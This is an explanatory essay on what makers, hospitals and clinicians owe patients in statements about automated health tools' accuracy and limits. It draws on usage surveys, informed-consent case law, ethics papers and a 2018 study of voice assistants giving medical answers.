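# Telling Patients What Automated Health Tools Can and Cannot Do

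## Automated health tools and the things they can say about themselves

An automated health tool, or health tool for short, is any computer system that gives members of the public information or advice about their health. Examples include symptom checkers on health websites, phone apps that assess a photograph of a mole, and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT when someone asks about a rash or a blood test. These tools are accurate enough to be useful, but they also make enough mistakes to do harm, and a person at home with a symptom usually has no independent way to tell whether an answer is right. Makers therefore accompany the answers with statements about the tool, such as a notice that a machine is writing, an accuracy figure, a warning, or an expression of doubt. Whether those statements do any good is partly an ethical question about what makers owe their users and partly an empirical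 question about what people do after reading them.

### The kinds of tool

Rule-based symptom checkers are the older technology. The program asks a fixed set of questions (where the pain is, how long it has lasted, whether it spreads to the arm), and each reply determines the next question until it reaches a list of possible causes or a recommendation about urgency. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier generation of health chatbots similarly, as following scripted dialogue trees or matching the user's words against a prepared knowledge base. People wrote every possible output in advance, so the maker can in principle check them all. However, a complaint that does not fit the questions gets a poor answer or none.

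General-purpose chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then generates replies piece by piece instead of selecting prewritten ones. A user can describe a complaint in ordinary words, paste in a lab report and ask follow-up questions, none of which a dialogue tree handles well. But the same question in different words may produce a different answer, and a fluent paragraph may contain an invented fact. Most recent research concerns these systems. Of the 286 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 93.4% examined general-purpose models. Only 149 studies had people as participants, and about half of those enrolled fewer than 100, so much of this research describes what chatbots write and provides rather little evidence about what patients do with it.

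In 2026 the large AI companies began to offer consumer health products built on their chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space inside ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, so that the model can use their test results. The company also reported that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions every week. The product opened to a small group from a waiting list in January, and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced its general release to US users in July. Microsoft released Copilot Health in March. It collects data from wearable devices, electronic health records and lab results, according to Nolan's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data* (2026). Anthropic offers similar features to some Claude users, according to Perrone's guide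 for the Associated Press, *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* (2026).

Other apps analyse images. The user photographs a patch of skin, and software trained on many labelled pictures estimates whether the spot looks dangerous. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern Medicine tested ten apps that analyse photos for skin cancer and found that none met benchmarks for accurately identifying worrying lesions. Chatbots now accept photographs too, which makes them less distinct from these apps. A dentist told Tanatarova that some patients arrive worried that they need a lot of dental work because of a chatbot's response to a picture of their teeth.

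Patients may never notice the remaining kind of tool. A patient writes to a clinic through its online portal, an LLM drafts a reply, and a clinician edits or approves the draft and sends it under their own name. Because the patient did not choose to consult a machine, the question of what the clinic should disclose differs from the one facing a chatbot's maker.

### How many people use them

In a poll of American adults in February and March 2026, the health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 32% had used AI tools or chatbots for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Many more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). But many search engines now place an AI-generated summary above their results, so the 32% probably understates how many people have read AI-generated health information.

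Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found nearly the same number with a different method. Their June 2026 Pew Research Center survey asked about eight specific reasons for using a chatbot, and 34% of adults said they had used one for at least one of them. A quarter of all adults used chatbots to figure out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The full results, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), show that 51% of adults use chatbots at all, so roughly two in three chatbot users use them for health.

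West Health's (2026) survey with Gallup gives a lower estimate. It found that one in four adults, or more than 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice, but it ran from October to December 2025, and use has been growing. A second poll by KFF (2026), from May, found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. That is close to KFF's figure of 32% for the whole past year, which suggests that either most people who try AI for health keep using it or use rose again in the spring. The two polls asked different questions, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

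Some of these people do not follow up with a professional after using the tool. KFF found that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health said they followed up with a professional.

### Six kinds of statement

Suppose a 55-year-old man feels tightness in his chest an hour after dinner and asks a chatbot whether it is serious. The chatbot replies that heartburn is the most likely cause. He may be about to take an antacid and go to bed. The table shows six kinds of statement that could accompany the reply, using wording and figures invented for this example.

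| Kind of statement | What it conveys | How it might read |
|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | A machine, not a person, wrote or helped to write the text | "You are chatting with an AI system, not with a doctor or nurse." |
| Intended purpose | The use that the maker declares for the product | "This service helps you prepare for medical appointments. It is not for diagnosing chest pain." |
| Performance statement | How well the tool does a stated task, for whom and compared with what | "In a test with 500 adults who had chest pain, this tool gave the right advice on urgency to 80 in every 100. Nurses on a telephone line did so for 85." |
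| Disclaimer | A short general warning, the same for every answer | "AI can make mistakes. This is not medical advice." |
| Limitation statement | The particular ways in which the tool fails, with or without the reasons | "This tool can mistake a heart attack for heartburn, because it knows only what you type and cannot examine you." |
| Uncertainty expression | How sure the tool is of this one answer | "Heartburn is the most likely cause, but there is about a 30% chance of something else, including a heart problem." |

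None of these is advice about the man's condition. Doctors told Perrone that chest pain, shortness of breath or a severe headache can signal an emergency, and that people with such symptoms should skip the chatbot and seek care immediately. A chatbot that tells the man to call an ambulance is giving him a medical answer, possibly the best one available, but that answer doesn't help him judge how far to trust the chatbot.

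Real notices tend to mix these kinds of statement. In its January announcement, OpenAI says its health product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which is a statement of intended purpose. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* uses almost the same wording but adds that the product does not replace professional medical advice, which is a disclaimer. The same page presents Copilot Health as a place to talk about "what your symptoms might mean". A man with a tight chest could fairly read that as an invitation to ask for something very close to a diagnosis, and the Pew figures suggest that many people use chatbots this way. Companies still word these statements carefully because a product's legal status often depends on its intended purpose.

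A performance statement is easy to get wrong because a single percentage leaves out most of what the reader needs. Perrone describes a 2024 Oxford University study of chatbots that newer ones have since replaced. When given a complete written scenario, the chatbots named the underlying condition 95% of the time. About 1,300 people then took part in a test with hypothetical conditions, and those who used chatbots made no better decisions than those who relied on online searches or their own judgment. People left out details that the chatbots needed, and the chatbots mixed good information with bad. Telling the man with the tight chest that the software was "95% accurate" would have badly misled him, because that figure is true only of the software working alone, and he has to supply the details himself. The definition in the table therefore requires a performance statement to include the task,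 the users and the comparison.

The six kinds of statement also differ in how closely they relate to the particular answer a patient is reading. A disclaimer is the same whether the answer is correct or dangerous, so it gives the patient no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Identity disclosures, declarations of purpose and overall accuracy figures share that weakness. A limitation statement is more useful because the patient can ask whether their own case is of the kind in which the tool fails. Only an uncertainty expression changes from answer to answer, and it helps only if the stated confidence matches how often such answers are correct, a property that researchers call calibration.

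### Trust, reliance and what a warning should change

Researchers who test these statements usually measure either trust or reliance, which are easy to confuse. Trust is the attitude that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. KFF, for example, measured trust when it found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. Reliance is behaviour, which researchers measure by recording what people do or decide, such as whether the man takes the antacid and goes to bed or rings for an ambulance anyway.

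Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. The KFF poll suggests that this is not rare in health, since 19% of those who had used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same of lacking a regular provider or an appointment. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of adults are uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% are comfortable. That question was about doctors using AI. In the same sample, a quarter said that they use chatbots to work out their symptoms, so discomfort with AI in medicine is a poor guide to what people do with it at home.

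Over-reliance means following a tool's wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and not when it is wrong, which requires some ability to tell the difference. A person who follows every answer from a very accurate tool will mostly do well, but Raees and Papangelis do not count that as appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying. Agreeing with a tool is also different from relying on it. If the man had already decided to call an ambulance before the chatbot recommended one, a researcher could not learn anything about the chatbot's influence from his call. To measure that influence, experimenters have participants decide, see the advice, and then decide again; 20 of the 22 studies in the review used such a step-by-step design.

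Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to those 22 after excluding work that did not measure appropriate reliance from people's actual decisions. Methods meant to improve appropriate reliance, such as explanations of the AI's advice, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers about symptoms, 80 right and 20 wrong. Its users cannot tell which are which and follow 90% of both, so they act on 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a blanket warning makes them warier of every answer and cuts that rate to 60%, they act on 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. If a selective warning instead affects only the wrong answers and stops them from following 12 of the 18, they still act on 72 right answers but only 6 wrong ones.

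| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed (over-reliance) | Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Blanket warning | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Selective warning | 72 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The blanket warning avoids 6 errors and loses 24 good answers, a ratio of four to one that follows from the tool's accuracy. As long as users cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, any general loss of confidence removes both in the proportion in which the tool produces them. For a tool that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would be nineteen to one, so a blanket warning loses more good answers per error avoided as the tool becomes more accurate.

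The blanket warning in the table is still worth giving if acting on a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as acting on a right one does good. Chest pain could well be such a case when the tool answers "heartburn", because someone who believes that answer when it is wrong can die, while someone who doubts it when it is right spends an evening in an emergency department. The warning does more harm than good when the tool correctly says "call an ambulance" and the warning persuades the man to ignore it. Its value also depends heavily on what people do once they have put the tool aside. "The alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it," Robert Wachter, an expert on medical technology at the University of California, San Francisco, told Perrone.

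Researchers could not tell the two warnings apart with a trust questionnaire, because trust might well fall after either. The total number of answers people follow could also be the same. The selective warning lowers that total from 90 to 78, with users acting on 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones. A milder blanket warning could also lower it to 78, but users would then be acting on about 62 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Because lower trust alone does not show that a warning worked, an experiment has to include both right and wrong answers and record separately what people did with each.

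## Why patients might be owed an account of a tool's limits

Experiments can show how a statement about a tool affects people's decisions, but not whether anyone has a duty to make it. Four arguments support such a duty, based on the patient's autonomy, the wrong of leaving people deceived, users' safety, and fairness about who bears the consequences of a bad decision. Critics reply that patients never hear about most of what shapes medical advice, and that the extra information may hurt the people it is meant to help.

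### Autonomy and informed consent

The argument from autonomy extends a principle that courts already apply to surgeons.

1. A decision about someone's health is their own only if they know the facts that are material to it, meaning those that a reasonable person would weigh.
2. How often a source of advice is wrong, and in what situations, is material to the decision whether to follow it.
3. Patients cannot find this out for themselves, but the tool's maker or the clinic that uses it can.
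4. The maker or the clinic should therefore tell them.

The idea of material facts comes from the law of informed consent. In 1959 a 19-year-old named Canterbury agreed to spinal surgery that, by his account, his doctor called no more serious than an everyday operation. He fell in hospital the next day and was left partially paralysed, according to his obituary in the Valley News. The surgeon had not told him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court rejected the older rule that doctors need to disclose only what other doctors customarily disclose. The judges held that the duty to disclose depends on the patient's right to decide, so a doctor must reveal any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. Doctors may not withhold a risk merely because the patient might then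 refuse a needed treatment. This test for disclosure survived, although the surgeon eventually won the case.

British law reached a similar position in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, had a 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders stick during birth. Her doctor did not tell her about this risk, and testified that she generally withheld it because women who knew of it would ask for caesareans. The baby was born with serious disabilities. The judges held that the doctor should have told Montgomery. They also widened the test of which risks are material to include any that the doctor knows, or should know, this particular patient would care about, even if most people would not. There is no set percentage above which a risk becomes material, and a doctor does not fulfil the duty by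 "bombarding the patient with technical information".

Both cases concern the dangers of a treatment, whereas a tool's error rate concerns how someone arrived at the recommendation. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a doctor who recommends removing a patient's prostate without mentioning that software led her to that advice. He concludes that American law would generally not hold her liable. US states divide about evenly between the *Canterbury* standard and the older one based on doctors' customs, and he doubts that a patient would win under either. Doctors draw on half-remembered lectures, colleagues' habits, journal articles and their last thirty patients, and nobody expects them to list these influences for patients. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, reads the doctrine the same way in Medical Economics' *Inside AI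 malpractice law* (2025).

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, turns this legal point into an ethical objection. He argues that if clinicians need not disclose the other influences on their judgement, it is unclear why they must disclose their use of machine learning. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), patients seldom hear about software that reads heart tracings or about UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors consult.

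*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* replies that AI tools differ from these aids. Clinicians often cannot explain the output, evidence of benefit is uneven, and the tools usually prompt an action when no one has asked for advice. Patients also say they want to know. In one survey cited by Stanford Health Policy, 63% of American adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. Hatherley does not accept such preferences as proof. He points out that many patients in a homophobic society might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but doctors would still have no duty to disclose their sexuality. The example shows that a preference alone does not create a duty to disclose. The differences between AI and older aids are a better reason for disclosure, though they would not apply to a well-tested tool that the clinician understands.

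Cohen argues that what a doctor must tell patients depends on whether the doctor has good reason to trust the source of the advice. That reason might come from a clinical trial or a regulator's approval. A doctor who chose a drug by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, would surely have to tell the patient, but a doctor who recommends aspirin need not explain how it works, because there is good evidence that it does. Cohen finds the ethical case for disclosure strongest when the doctor has no good reason to trust the software, or when a hospital or insurer limits the doctor's freedom to overrule it.

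The man with the tight chest, who asks a chatbot at home, has no doctor to weigh its answer against anything else. The chatbot's reliability is therefore as material to his decision as the risk of paralysis was to Canterbury's, and the argument from autonomy is strongest in his situation. However, the consent law behind that argument does not cover him, because it governs people who treat patients, and the chatbot's maker does not treat him.

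### Fluent answers and the beliefs they invite

The argument from non-deception does not need a doctor–patient relationship.

1. Someone who leads another person into a false belief, even without lying, should correct it if acting on it could hurt them.
2. A fluent, confident answer leads many people to believe that it is about as reliable as a doctor's.
3. The maker designed the tool to answer in that manner, and knows from testing that the belief is false for some kinds of question.
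4. The maker should therefore correct the belief.

Cohen doubts that a doctor deceives anyone by failing to mention software. But he also discusses a New Jersey case, *Perna v Pirozzi* (1983), in which silence did wrong the patient. Perna said he had asked for Dr Pirozzi to remove his kidney stones, and the consent form named Pirozzi. Two colleagues operated while Pirozzi was off duty. This was normal in their practice, which decided who would operate just beforehand and did not tell patients so. The court held that Perna could sue. The practice had given him a reason to expect a particular surgeon, so it could not stay silent about the substitution. Cohen thinks the comparison with medical AI gets stronger as the software's recommendation comes closer to replacing the doctor's.

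A chatbot's maker has likewise given users a reason to believe it, by training it to sound as it does. In *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, Du, Paluch and colleagues (2024) recorded one patient asking GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, about chronic neck pain while a doctor watched. GPT-4 repeated that it was not a doctor and then suggested drugs such as ibuprofen. The patient thought this seemed right. The doctor objected that constant use would make the drug less effective, which the patient had not mentioned. The transcript does not show who was right about ibuprofen, and one patient proves little about patients in general. But the exchange shows how someone can read several disclaimers and still have no way to spot a doubtful answer.

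Most people may already know that chatbots make mistakes, which would also weaken the premise about what users believe. In *Canterbury v Spence* the judges excused doctors from mentioning dangers that people of average sophistication know about, such as infection after an operation. "AI can make mistakes" may fall under that exception. The man with the tight chest is much less likely to know that a chatbot can miss a heart attack if he doesn't think to mention the ache in his arm. If so, the argument supports statements of specific limits better than general disclaimers. The maker could also meet the duty by training the model to ask about the arm and to sound less certain when it lacks the answer.

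### Foreseeable misuse

The argument from safety treats a health tool as a product that can injure its users.

1. Anyone who puts a product into other people's hands, and can foresee that some of them will come to harm through it, should take reasonable precautions.
2. Makers of health tools can foresee that people will leave out symptoms, or treat "probably heartburn" as a reason to go to bed.
3. Users often cannot see the danger, and a warning costs the maker little.
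4. The maker should therefore warn them.

Hatherley objects that a warning is a poor remedy for a dangerous tool. If software performs badly in a new hospital or for some ethnic groups, he argues, the hospital should restrict it or stop using it until someone shows it is reliable. Asking patients to accept the risk reduces the pressure on the people who could remove it. He lists existing precautions, including audits for bias, monitoring after release, and "silent" testing, in which the software runs on real cases without affecting anyone's care. This is a good argument for repairing tools first, but no repair removes every error, and a hospital that waits for a perfect tool may deny patients one that is better than their present care. Makers still have to warn about the errors that remain after reasonable repair.

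What makers are expected to foresee also needs a limit, or they would have to warn about everything. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, treats it as an open legal question what counts as unforeseeable misuse of a tool with no officially approved uses and no established pattern of use. The Pew survey shows a well-established pattern of use for general-purpose chatbots, so no large developer can plausibly claim that it didn't expect questions about symptoms.

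Unlike the argument from autonomy, the argument from safety supports only warnings that work. A blanket warning can make people reject more right answers than wrong ones. If the lost answers mattered more than the avoided errors, safety would be a reason to withhold the warning, though autonomy would still be a reason to give it. The UK Supreme Court resolved this conflict for doctors in Montgomery. The doctor believed that caesareans were against most of her patients' interests, but the court held that this did not entitle her to keep the risk from them. Doctors may stay silent only in narrow circumstances, such as when disclosure would seriously damage the patient's health. Makers of automated tools can often avoid the conflict by describing each failure precisely, which gives people less reason to doubt the tool's other answers.

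### Responsibility for the outcome

The argument from responsibility starts from the fact that someone who follows a wrong answer bears the result in their own body.

1. It is fair to leave a person with the bad results of a risky choice only if they knew the risk when they chose.
2. Makers who tell users to rely on a health tool at their own risk are leaving them with those results.
3. Such makers must therefore tell users what the risk is.

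The UK Supreme Court drew a similar connection in *Montgomery*, describing patients as adults who can understand that treatment is uncertain, accept responsibility for risks to their own lives and live with the consequences. It also suggested that patients who take responsibility for a choice may be less likely to sue when it turns out badly.

Hatherley fears that clinicians, hospitals and developers would use disclosure to shield themselves from blame for tools they should have designed or used better, while patients would get only a sentence about possible errors. According to Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, clinic forms have become so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them, and patients who refuse to sign usually cannot get care there.

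The objection is strong against most real disclaimers, but it rests on a misreading of the argument. The argument is that people are responsible only if they knew the risk, which does not make them responsible whenever someone has told them about it. They also need to be able to act on the knowledge. The man who reads "AI can make mistakes" cannot tell whether the answer "heartburn" is one of them. Some people also have no real alternative, such as those in KFF's poll who turned to AI because of the cost of seeing a provider. Nor does a warning excuse a fault that the maker knew about and could have fixed. The argument therefore does not support a disclaimer that shifts blame without helping anyone decide differently.

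### The case against telling patients

Hatherley's paper is the most systematic attack on what he calls the disclosure thesis, the claim that clinicians have an ethical duty to tell patients when they use machine learning. He considers only software that advises a clinician and does not keep learning after approval. Among other arguments, he responds to Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who argue that patients have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and so must know when it is used. They base this right on rational concerns about the future, such as the concern that a few companies may monopolise diagnosis. Hatherley replies that patients have rational concerns about many features of modern medicine, such as insurers' control over treatment, but have no right to refuse them all. He adds that a right to refuse AI diagnosis would require hospitals to maintain scanners both with and without machine learning.

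He is less convincing on what a reasonable patient would want to know. People tend to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a human's, which researchers call algorithm aversion. He argues that because this aversion is irrational, a reasonable patient would not change a decision on learning that a doctor had used such a tool. But wariness is irrational only if the tool is better and the patient has reason to think so. A patient who hesitates over a system that nobody has tested on people like them is being reasonable.

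Hatherley sees a double standard in asking doctors to disclose an algorithm's possible racial bias when they never disclose their own. *Race in the Machine* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that racial injustice might look like a country whose law and ethics do not require telling people of colour that a technology managing their health probably encodes centuries of unequal care. Hatherley's comparison may be fair, but it could equally support telling patients more about doctors' biases. The two cases also differ in practice, because a developer can measure and publish an algorithm's error rate for each group, which is much harder to do for an individual doctor.

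*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and records, but less clear claims over the tools a clinician reasons with. A patient's objection to an LLM is therefore stronger when it protects a specific interest, such as keeping records away from an outside company or avoiding a model that nobody has validated in the patient's population.

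Another objection is that disclosure can overload patients, even if they have a right to the information. Cohen notes that a long list of disclosures makes it hard for patients to distinguish serious risks from trivial ones, and that studies find most patients don't understand even well-designed consent materials. Kusterbeck reports that lengthy consent procedures also take up clinicians' time and can make patients anxious. Cohen's partial answer is that disclosure can help even if patients don't read it, because a hospital that has to describe its software publicly may choose the software more carefully. That is plausible, but it is as much a reason for a public register as for another patient form.

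Disclosure may deter people from useful care. Hospitals adopt these tools because they believe patients will do better on average, so a patient who rejects sound advice after hearing the word "AI" is worse off for the disclosure. The strength of this objection depends on how good the tool is and on how patients react to being told about it, which experiments can test.

### Information that people can use and check

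The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill propose treating informing as something that one person does with another, and that can fail. The speaker has to be accurate, but the audience must also be able to understand the information, see how it applies to their own situation, and judge whether to believe it. Manson and O'Neill criticise the assumption, common in the dispute over overload, that informing someone means handing information over. On that view, a company has done its duty once the text appears on the screen.

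By that standard, "AI can make mistakes" is accurate and easy to understand but gives the man with the tight chest nothing he can act on. "95% accurate" gives him a figure he has no way to judge. "This tool can mistake a heart attack for heartburn, because it uses only what you type" is better on both counts, because he can see that it applies to him and can check the reason against what he typed.

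The requirement that people can judge what they hear can be met indirectly. Few patients can assess a doctor's competence themselves, but Du and colleagues point out that a doctor has a licence, professional duties and a body that hears complaints, all of which give a stranger some reason for confidence. Similarly, Cohen's doctor trusts aspirin because others have tested it. Naming an independent evaluator and a person who handles errors could give patients comparable reasons to trust a health tool.

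O'Neill (2001) argued in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that informed consent provides only a limited ethical justification. People consent to something as it is described to them, and no description is complete, so their consent can't be complete either. Consent procedures should therefore let people control how much information they receive and change their minds later. For a health tool, this suggests giving patients a short statement of the failures that matter most, with more detail for those who want it.

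### Ask, tell or neither

Hospitals cannot work through all these arguments for every piece of software, so Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and two colleagues, Char and Xu, developed a simpler test, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. According to a summary in the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they argue that telling patients about every tool is impractical and not always good for patients, because it may overwhelm them and erode trust. Under their framework, a health system should ask patients' permission to use some tools and tell them about others, but need do neither for the rest.

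According to Mello, whether a hospital should tell patients about an AI tool depends on the risk of physical harm and on whether patients have a meaningful opportunity to exercise agency. The risk depends on the tool, how likely its errors are to get past staff and reach the patient, and how severe the harm would be. Patients can exercise agency by opting out or by changing their own behaviour in a way that serves their interests. When a hospital does tell patients, Mello recommends that it explain that it is using an AI tool, what the tool does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's part is, why the hospital believes the tool improves care, how the hospital monitors its performance (including for subgroups of patients), and any choice the patient has about its use.

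The question about agency is the framework's most useful contribution because it makes the hospital consider what a patient could do with the information. Its drawback is that a dangerous tool patients cannot avoid scores low on agency, possibly because the hospital never offered them a choice. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* proposes a somewhat different scale, based on risk, with no option to tell patients nothing. It calls for simple disclosure for low-risk systems, the patient's assent for those in between, and full informed consent or refusal for high-risk ones.

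Neither Hatherley's argument nor Mello's framework was written with a patient alone at home in mind. According to Stanford Health Policy, Mello and her colleagues chose tools with human oversight because autonomous AI is rare in health care. That may be true in hospitals, but millions of people describe their symptoms to chatbots without such oversight.

### What developers, health services and clinicians each owe

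Different people know different things about a tool, which suggests a way to divide the duties.

| Who | What they are best placed to know | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How they trained and tested the tool, and where it failed | Repair of known faults, and an account of the remaining ones to the hospital that buys the tool, or directly to the user if there is no hospital |
| Health service | How the tool performs on local patients and how staff use it | Testing and monitoring, instructions to staff, and a policy on what patients hear about each tool |
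| Clinician | The particular patient, and how far the tool influenced the decision | Honest answers to questions, and an explanation without being asked when the tool drove the decision or may not suit this patient |

The duties depend on one another, since a doctor cannot tell patients about a limitation the developer never disclosed. Mello advises hospitals to ask developers how closely the training population resembles their own patients, what the tool did badly in testing, and what problems users should watch for. She leaves open whether developers have any legal duty to the patient when a clinician makes the final decision.

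There is little law on the other links. Cohen cites a Washington case about surgical robots in which the court held that manufacturers must warn hospitals. He also describes a Utah case in which a badly injured child needed a ventilator during a move between floors. The hospital allowed staff to use a machine brought in for a sales demonstration, but it failed, and the child died shortly afterwards. The court held that a hospital should have its own duty to obtain informed consent when it authorises unfamiliar equipment, though few courts have followed that ruling. The reasoning applies fairly well to AI, because a hospital that adopts new software may know more about its problems than the doctors who use it.

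Clinicians owe patients honesty above all. Cohen thinks a doctor who falsely denies relying on AI when a patient asks could be liable even under present law. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, see a way forward in shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. The doctor can then mention the software's advice as one reason for a recommendation. Clinicians have a lighter duty when patients themselves bring in a chatbot's answer. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* does not call for clinicians to certify every product a patient chooses, and treats discussing a product as harm reduction rather than endorsement.

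### Three hard cases

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the marketing of IDx-DR, which examines images of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Cohen explains that in a primary care office the tool either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the image. Suppose a clinic has such a tool, which is better than the family doctor at finding the disease, and the nearest specialist is three hours away. A vague warning about AI could frighten patients away from a test that might save their sight, so safety is a reason not to give one. But if the principle in *Montgomery* applies, the clinic may not stay silent to steer patients towards the test. It can avoid both mistakes by telling patients how often the tool and the doctor each miss the disease, and telling them to come back before the year is up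 if their vision changes.

Some patients may be owed an account of a tool's limits even if the tool is more accurate on average. Cohen imagines a breast cancer tool trained on data from too few African-American women, making its recommendations worse for them. It might still be better for them than the alternative, or nobody might know whether it is. He suggests that doctors could owe those patients a specific disclosure, much as they would when offering a cancer drug that has worked only on other cancers. An accurate tool may also rank treatments by priorities a patient does not share. Hatherley mentions that IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to preserve its quality, and a patient with the opposite priority needs to know that. He would leave it to the clinician to know the priorities built into the software and discuss the options accordingly,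 but this does not work when patients use a tool without a clinician.

In the next case, the patient never uses the tool himself. Mello uses an invented example in which software called VitalSign scans 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reaches 25%. Mr Park has unusual vital signs because of his other illnesses and recent surgery. The software sends no alert, his nurse notices the sepsis too late, and he dies. Telling Mr Park about VitalSign on admission would probably not have saved him, since he could not have watched his own record or adjusted the threshold. The nurse needed the limitation statement, because she could have checked him more often if she had known that the software did badly with patients like him. Mr Park scores close to zero on Mello's question about agency, and the argument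 from responsibility does not apply to him because he made no choice. The hospital owed him a well-tested system and well-informed staff. A public list of the hospital's tools would still let his family find out afterwards what had happened.

The last case is a general chatbot that its maker never sold for health. The argument from autonomy cannot rely on consent law here, because there is no doctor and no treatment, but the other arguments apply more directly. The maker can foresee that people will ask about their health, however it markets the product, and a fluent answer about chest pain encourages the same belief as one from a product sold for health. The maker might object that it promised nothing about medicine, and that nobody expects a search engine or a public library to warn readers about every subject. Unlike a library, though, the software responds to the user's particular complaint,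 so the maker can have it recognise a health question and state the relevant limitation then.

No hospital or clinician checks the answer before the user acts on it, so the developer has almost all of the duties that several people share in the hospital cases. These duties go beyond giving users a notice. Du and colleagues ask who, in an LLM health service, decides what it may be used for, monitors its failures, reviews disputed advice and supports the patient afterwards. A developer could avoid these duties by making the model refuse all health questions, but then people with nowhere else to ask would get no answers.

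## What people believe health tools can do

Developers can't correct users' beliefs about a tool until someone finds out what those beliefs are. The man with the tight chest could be mistaken in at least three ways. He may think the chatbot looked up his symptoms in a medical reference work, which is a mistake about the source of its information. He may think it would have asked about his arm if the arm mattered, which is a mistake about what it can detect when he doesn't mention it. Or he may think a nurse reads these conversations and would ring him if he were in danger, which is a mistake about whether anyone is monitoring them. These mistakes need different corrections, since giving him an accuracy figure would not correct his belief about the nurse.

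### Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in 2018

One of the most detailed records of people acting on a tool's answers predates LLM chatbots. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) had 54 adults ask Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical problems in a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston. Only eight used such an assistant regularly, and 22 had never tried one. But 52 of the 54 had adequate health literacy on a standard test, so trouble with medical words probably doesn't explain the results.

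The researchers wrote nine problems about medicines and four about emergencies. Each required the participant to weigh several facts together, and a wrong decision could do harm. In one problem, someone with asthma, a nut allergy and a prescription for a blood thinner wants to know what to take for a headache. In another, a friend at dinner has trouble breathing and her face looks puffy.

Each participant got two medicine problems and one emergency for each assistant. They read each problem, then handed back the written description and kept only a card with any medical terms. They had up to five minutes to question the assistant in their own words, as many times as they liked. A researcher then asked what they would do next. The researchers had demonstrated how to start each assistant but did not explain what it could do. Afterwards, an internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm the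 reported actions could cause, taking into account that someone might repeat them.

Participants gave up or ran out of time on 226 of the 394 tasks (57%) and reported an action in the other 168. Of those actions, 49 (29%) could have caused some harm, including 27 (16%) that could have caused a death. These are 12% and 7% of all tasks. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, a later paper on the same problem, repeats the 29% and 16% as shares of queries. This overstates the assistants' danger, because most queries led to no action.

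| Assistant | Tasks that ended without an action | Potentially harmful actions | Of which potentially fatal | Median trust rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 92% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Google Assistant | 56% | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Siri | 22% | 27 | 18 | 6 |

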